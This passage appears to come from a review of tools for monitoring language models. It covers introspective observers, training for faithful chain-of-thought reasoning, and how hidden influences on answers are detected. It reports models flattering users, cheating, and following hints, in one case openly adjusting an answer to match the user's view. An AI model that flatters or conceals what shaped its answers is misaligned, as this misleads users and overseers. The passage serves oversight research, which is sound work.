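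*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about introspection. It adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trains it, partly on data made with the CHIVE procedure, to answer questions about what the model did. On tests of misconduct such as flattery and cheating, the observer scored 0.907, against 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper takes as evidence that sharing the model's weights helps. But these two also did much worse than the outside model, which had no such training, so they may have been poor monitors.

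Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the written reasoning instead. They rewarded reasoning that let another model predict the answer on a changed input, and had the model rewrite reasoning that failed. On one dataset, a monitor reading the reasoning could detect 87% of influential hints, up from 12% before training, with false alarms below 3%. If hints change 20% of answers, an answer whose reasoning raises no alarm would now have only about a 3% chance of having been changed by a hint. The model still followed hints, but its reasoning now showed this. In one case, it wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

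This improvement carried over to new kinds of hint and new datasets, but not to hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The monitor's score rose only from 53% to 57% on those hints, compared with 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer. When Hase and Potts trained on ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about "least" instead of "most", predictions improved by only about two percentage points. On two of four datasets, the improvement came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning. Training on one type of change did not help with the other. A developer who reports that a model is now open about its reasons should therefore say which kinds of influence the test covered.

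### Using a tool that fails the test

A tool that doesn't improve predictions can still suggest what to test. When Claude answered an English message in Russian, an NLA suggested a hypothesis that led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to the faulty training data.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary even for that. They described this case and three others from the same paper to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, it takes almost no effort to ask a language model for guesses before using the tool, and then see what the tool adds.

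Tools often disagree, so comparing their outputs may not make a hypothesis more credible. Denamganaï compared the concepts that an NLA and an activation oracle found in the same activation. On a scale where 0% is the overlap expected from unrelated conversations and 100% is complete agreement, the two tools scored 9% to 25%.

Each hypothesis then needs an edit that should change the behaviour and one that should not. In the Twitch case, the NLA's output suggested that Gemma had picked a famous streamer, and the prompt suggested that it had copied a default setting. Changing only the default, to a meaningless name, made "xqc" disappear from the answers. A full CHIVE investigation costs about two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

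Some proposed causes, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested, can't be isolated by a clean edit to the prompt. Researchers can instead change the model's activations and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. If they can't do that either, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating a causal claim from these tools as no more than "suggestive evidence".
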